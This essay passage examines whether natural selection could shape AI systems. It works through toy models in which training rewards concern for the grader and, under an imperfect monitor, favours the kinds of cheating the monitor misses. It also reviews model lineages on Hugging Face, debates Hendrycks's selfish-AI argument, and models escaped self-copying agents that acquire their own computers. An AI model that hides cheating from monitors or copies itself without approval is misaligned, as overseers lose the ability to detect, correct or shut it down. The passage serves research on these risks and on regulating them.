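Ease of change also affects which motive training strengthens. Suppose *b* in the toy policy has three times as much influence on behaviour, so the strength is *a* + 3*b*. Starting again from 0.2 and 0, gradient descent stops with *a* at 0.28 and *b* at 0.24. Concern for the grader now accounts for 0.72 of the behaviour, though it began at zero. Training stops there because the error is zero, and a policy motivated only by the task would score no better. Real motives are unlikely to sit in single parameters, but the question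 of which changes raise the score soonest also arises in a large network.

The missing step weakens reassuring arguments as well as alarming ones. A policy that cares about exactly what its developers intended would also score well, but that doesn't show that training will find it. Drexler's inference has a related weakness, since a motive that isn't part of the score can still develop through imitation or because it helps with the task.

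Concealment may evolve more easily than it seems. Ofria's programs had no motives, but they evolved to hide their copying speed because doing so let them make more copies outside the test. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would hide its selfishness from developers only if it were already selfish, so selection against visible selfishness can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good objection to scenarios that begin with a scheming agent, but Ofria's programs evolved concealment without starting that way.

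Training can create the same conditions with an imperfect monitor. Suppose cheating earns 5 points if the monitor misses it and loses 10 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches a share *d* of one kind of cheating, that kind earns 5 − 15*d* points on average. Training favours it over honest behaviour worth 0 points whenever the monitor catches less than a third of it. Each drop of one percentage point in the chance of detection adds 0.15 points, so even small changes that make cheating harder to detect raise its average reward from the start. If the monitor at first catches 40 per cent of cheating overall, cheating loses a point on average and should become rarer. But if some kinds are harder to catch than others, training reduces the obvious ones and strengthens those that the monitor usually misses.

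## Selection among released models

After a model has finished training, people copy it, modify it, pay to use it or replace it with a rival, and some of these decisions shape later models. Finished models could therefore form a Darwinian population even if their training involved no selection. To do so, they must meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differential fitness. They plainly vary, but heredity and differential fitness are harder to check because a model can influence its successors in several ways.

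### What counts as a descendant

Fine-tuning produces the clearest family lines. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree in which the root is a pretrained model and every other model is trained starting from the parameters of exactly one parent. The same training would have produced a different child from a different parent, and heredity requires this kind of dependence.

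The link is weaker when a company trains its next model from scratch. The company may reuse the old model's code and data, or train the new model on the old one's outputs (distillation), but it may also use methods that rivals have published. Borrowing from rivals lowers heritability, as blending did with the maze policies. If companies copy one another so freely that each new model depends only on the industry average, heritability is zero, even though every new model closely resembles the old ones.

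Boudry and Friederich call such borrowing horizontal transmission, and argue that natural selection explains less about AI systems as their lines of descent become more tangled. Bacteria also pass genes horizontally, so horizontal transmission doesn't rule out selection, but it may change the unit of selection. A training method that works can spread from company to company while the models first trained with it disappear. The method then has a clearer line of descent than any model.

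### Family trees on Hugging Face

The best evidence on model lineages comes from Hugging Face, where developers publish models for others to download and modify. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models there and linked modified models to their documented parents. In one family, a model from IBM had 18 children. Thirteen were quantizations, which store parameters less precisely to save memory, and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations.

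Reproductive success on the platform is extremely uneven. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 pairs of parent and fine-tuned child and about 120 million pairs of siblings, so the average fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings. The average is this high because a few parents have thousands of children, while most models have none. The family trees are also shallow, with only about 21 per cent of fine-tuned models having a documented grandparent and about 6 per cent a great-grandparent. Selection has therefore had few generations to accumulate changes.

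Uneven reproduction doesn't by itself show selection. Developers may choose a parent because a famous company released it, and a child doesn't inherit its parent's publicity. The most downloaded model also isn't always the one with the most children. In the study, the most downloaded model detects explicit images, while FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most children. Downloaded copies have little effect on the number of later downloads, because users normally download from the original page, even though each download makes an exact copy that could count as offspring.

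To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues treated a model's metadata as its DNA. The metadata is a short text record of details such as the model's licence, task and languages. They turned each record into a list of numbers, one per term, with more weight on rare terms, and calculated the cosine similarity of the lists. This is 0 if two records share no terms and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. They repeated the analysis with plain term counts and with the number of single-character edits needed to turn one record into another. They also compared model cards, the longer documents in which developers describe their models. They measured a trait's mutation rate as the share of parent–child pairs in which it differs. The rate was 15 per cent for licences and 23 per cent for tasks.

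Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, as expected from heredity. But siblings were usually more alike than parent and child, the reverse of what random mutation would produce. If a parent's record has ten entries and each child changes one at random, parent and child share nine entries, while two siblings usually share only eight. If every child changes the same entry in the same way, siblings share all ten. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the mutations are fast and directed. However, a fine-tuned model's record includes a tag naming its parent, which siblings share and the parent lacks, so a comparison that included this tag would exaggerate how alike siblings are.

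Single traits also tend to change in one direction. Laufer and colleagues ordered licences so that as many changes as possible between parent and child models went the same way. 84 per cent did, compared with about half if changes were random. Licences tend to move from restrictive and commercial ones to permissive ones, sometimes against the parent's terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires developers to pass its conditions on to anyone who receives a modified model, yet it most often changes to licences with no such requirement. Children also list fewer languages than their parents, with a shift towards English, and their model cards are about half as long.

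Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. In the Price equation, though, a consistent difference between parents and children belongs in the transmission term, not the selection term. Licences would loosen in the same way even if every model had exactly one child. Showing selection would require a separate measurement of whether models leave more descendants because their licences are permissive. Laufer and colleagues call these directional trends "drift", but they aren't drift in the biological sense.

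Metadata can also miss important traits of a model, because fine-tuning may change its behaviour without changing its record. *PhyloLM* (2024) infers family trees from behaviour instead. Its "genes" are snippets of mathematical text and code, and its "alleles" are the different ways models continue them. These behavioural traits are closer than metadata to the traits that matter in arguments about whether selection will make AI systems dangerous.

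### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known of these arguments. It concludes that the most influential future AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that increase their own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

He starts with variation, arguing that there will be many different agents because armies, companies and private users need different things, and because a varied group of systems often makes better decisions than a single one. This premise is hard to dispute, given how many models already exist.

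His second premise is retention, his term for heredity. He accepts any similarity between successive versions, including similarity from imitation or from reusing data and designs, and notes that the Price equation doesn't require copying. This makes the premise easy to satisfy but weak, since the equation fits almost any process. His conclusion holds only if the particular traits that make agents selfish pass from one version to the next.

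The third premise is that agents will spread at different rates. Hendrycks lists traits that could help an agent spread, such as being useful, merely seeming useful, being hard to switch off, and acquiring power. He imagines two systems, one easy to deactivate and the other so involved in daily operations that removing it would be inconvenient. The second will probably last longer. But if it lasts because of how the customer's office is organised, its successors won't inherit the advantage. The premise is more convincing for a trait like flattery, which fine-tuned copies can inherit through the parameters.

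Hendrycks also claims that competition will wear down human control. In his scenario, a company checks its agent's work carefully at first, finds nothing wrong for months, and drops the checks to save money. It then gives the agent vaguer instructions and access to a bank account, and rivals that hold back lose business. Hendrycks sees an early stage of this in the move from programs with readable rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that their makers can't fully explain. That history shows developers giving up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that they would accept agents that work against them, since an opaque system can still do what its owner wants.

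The last premise is that natural selection usually favours selfishness. Altruism evolves in nature under special conditions, such as kinship or repeated exchange. Hendrycks doubts that these conditions would protect people from much more capable AI systems. He gives the example of two agents, one told not to break the law and the other told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it should do better.

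How much better law-breaking agents do than law-abiding ones depends on what happens when someone finds out. Suppose the ratio of law-breaking to law-abiding agents rises by 5 per cent in each round of purchasing, and law-breakers start with 1 per cent of the market. They reach half the market after about 94 rounds, which might not take long because, as Hendrycks points out, generations of AI systems could be very short. But if customers and courts also remove 10 per cent of the law-breakers in each round, the ratio falls by 5.5 per cent per round and they die out. Any removal rate above 4.8 per cent is enough. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which kind of agent will win.

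### Breeding in a competitive market

The comparison with dog breeding leads to Boudry and Friederich's main objection, that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. They argue that he shows only that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but bases his expectation of selfishness on wild animals, which evolved under blind selection. In an appendix, he dismisses the distinction between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant.

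Boudry and Friederich place AI development in what Godfrey-Smith calls a Darwinian space, in which evolving populations differ by degree along several dimensions. These include how accurately parents transmit their traits and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. AI systems are a marginal case on several of these dimensions, above all because intelligent designers influence both which variants appear and which survive.

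Hendrycks could answer that competitive pressure keeps designers from getting the results they want. Boudry and Friederich reply that other risky technologies have become safer despite competition. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish failures. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although early critics predicted that competition would erode its standards.

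These examples show that competition need not erode safety, but they depend on failures being visible. Everyone notices a plane crash and knows whose plane it was. A model that gives millions of people slightly worse advice may go unnoticed, and its maker then loses nothing. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses than earlier technologies and is harder to understand. They compare its opacity with crop breeding, in which people who knew nothing about genes sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. Such accidents don't make potatoes selfish, as they rightly point out, but they do show that a breeder can fully control reproduction and still produce something harmful.

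Their reassurance also holds only as long as people keep that control. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money could pose a grave danger. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that current trends may soon produce AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve.

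In their later reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues describe how their "breeder" setting could turn into an open "ecosystem". A system that can deceive people could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including copying itself with inherited variation. Hendrycks's account doesn't require deception, because people could hand over control for convenience. Müller and colleagues cite papers in which models copied themselves, and accept that evolution didn't produce this ability. In controlled tests, official evaluators have found that models can complete many of the separate steps needed to copy themselves, but this doesn't show that a population of copies could sustain itself outside a laboratory.

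Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how near the danger is and whether today's deceptive behaviour is a step towards it. The paper's full title also warns of a "major transition in evolution", which is a much larger claim, because software could evolve in harmful ways without causing such a transition. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight of them in nearly four billion years.

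### Customers and mates

In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen asks whether customers' choices shape AI models the way mate choice shapes animals. Mate choice can favour traits that harm the chooser. In Cowen's example, a woman who prefers "cads", men who sleep around, may be worse off with such a man, but her sons may sleep around too and spread her genes.

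Suppose a woman who chooses a cad raises 1.8 children on average instead of 2, half of them sons. If each son fathers three children and each daughter, sharing her mother's taste, has 1.8, the woman has about 4.3 grandchildren. A woman who chooses a faithful man, and whose children each have two, has 4. The taste for cads can spread even though women who have it raise fewer children, because mothers pass on the taste along with the trait it favours.

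Cowen considers the selection pressures on AI relatively benign because the market doesn't reward models for making their buyers worse off. Customers pay for models they like and buy again only if satisfied, and developers make more of the kinds of models that earn them money. This favours usefulness, but also flattery. His main exception is armies, which may pay for models that are good at killing. He expects armies to value obedience too, so he thinks the danger there comes from the people giving the orders.

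The difference he identifies is real, since buying a model doesn't give a customer's children a taste for it. But a model that talks to its customers every day could change what they want. If a companion chatbot makes its users less interested in other people, it increases the demand for chatbots like itself, and the trait and the taste for it again spread together. Purchases also reflect only the buyer's interests, and this problem isn't confined to armies. A company may be pleased with an agent that deceives its competitors or breaks the law without getting caught, while the people this harms have no say in whether the model sells.

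### From breeding to natural selection

AI systems would have moved from breeding to natural selection if they made copies of themselves without human approval, obtained their own resources to run those copies, and differed in inherited traits that affected how well they did both.

Approval here has to cover general rules as well as single decisions. A company's software may start a thousand more copies of an agent on a busy morning without anyone approving each one, but people wrote the rule and can switch the copies off. Copies need computers, and as long as the owners supply these knowingly, they can end a lineage by withdrawing them. An agent that earns money to rent machines, or breaks into other people's, no longer depends on owners knowingly supplying computers.

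Without inherited differences, a system can spread but can't evolve by natural selection. These differences can be outside the model's parameters. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine inherited code, and Rana and Singh also list prompts, memories and tools among the things copies could inherit. The changes don't have to be random, either. Stuff, in an article on the evolvable AI paper, describes how a language model might work out which functions it needs to survive, then find suitable code and add it to itself, much as bacteria pick up genes from one another.

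In a discussion with readers, Boudry points to computer viruses as a long natural experiment. They have spread without permission since the 1980s but have never come close to taking over the internet, because an industry works to remove them. This is good evidence about unapproved copying but much weaker evidence about evolution, since Boudry and Friederich's paper lists most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, with no source of new variation.

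Variation can turn a failing outbreak into a growing one. Suppose 100 copies of an agent escape, and each makes 0.9 further copies on average before defenders remove it. If the copies are identical, the outbreak dies out after about 1,000 copies, including the original 100. But if one new copy in 10,000 has a heritable change that raises its average to 1.1, there is about a 9 per cent chance that such a variant appears among the 900 new copies. Most variants would still die out early by chance, but about 18 per cent would establish a growing population. The risk is therefore about 1.6 per cent per outbreak, so small outbreaks that usually fail become dangerous if there are many of them.

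Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent systems that control their own reproduction might plan their evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. That could be true of a single system without rivals. If there are several lineages, those whose plans produce more lasting copies will become more common, whatever the others intended, even if each plans carefully. Boudry and Friederich say something similar about markets, where companies plan their own products but the overall result may be one nobody wanted.

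It is less certain what natural selection would favour. One of Boudry's readers notes that feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into their ancestors, so escaped AI systems might at first keep much of their trained behaviour. Selection would begin to change that behaviour, however, as soon as some of it slowed copying. The reader also argues that viruses benefit from spreading, not from killing their hosts, and that an AI system might spread best by getting on with people. This is possible, but a parasite can do a lot of damage without killing its host.

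Rana and Singh want regulators to look for these changes before they are complete, by asking whether each system can "become a lineage". They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent covering prompts, memories, tools and merged models, and they would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing on their own. Regulators could use such records to check whether some variants were multiplying faster than others, and whether a person had chosen those variants. The records would work best for systems still under a developer's control, because an agent that had copied itself onto stolen computers would no longer appear in them.
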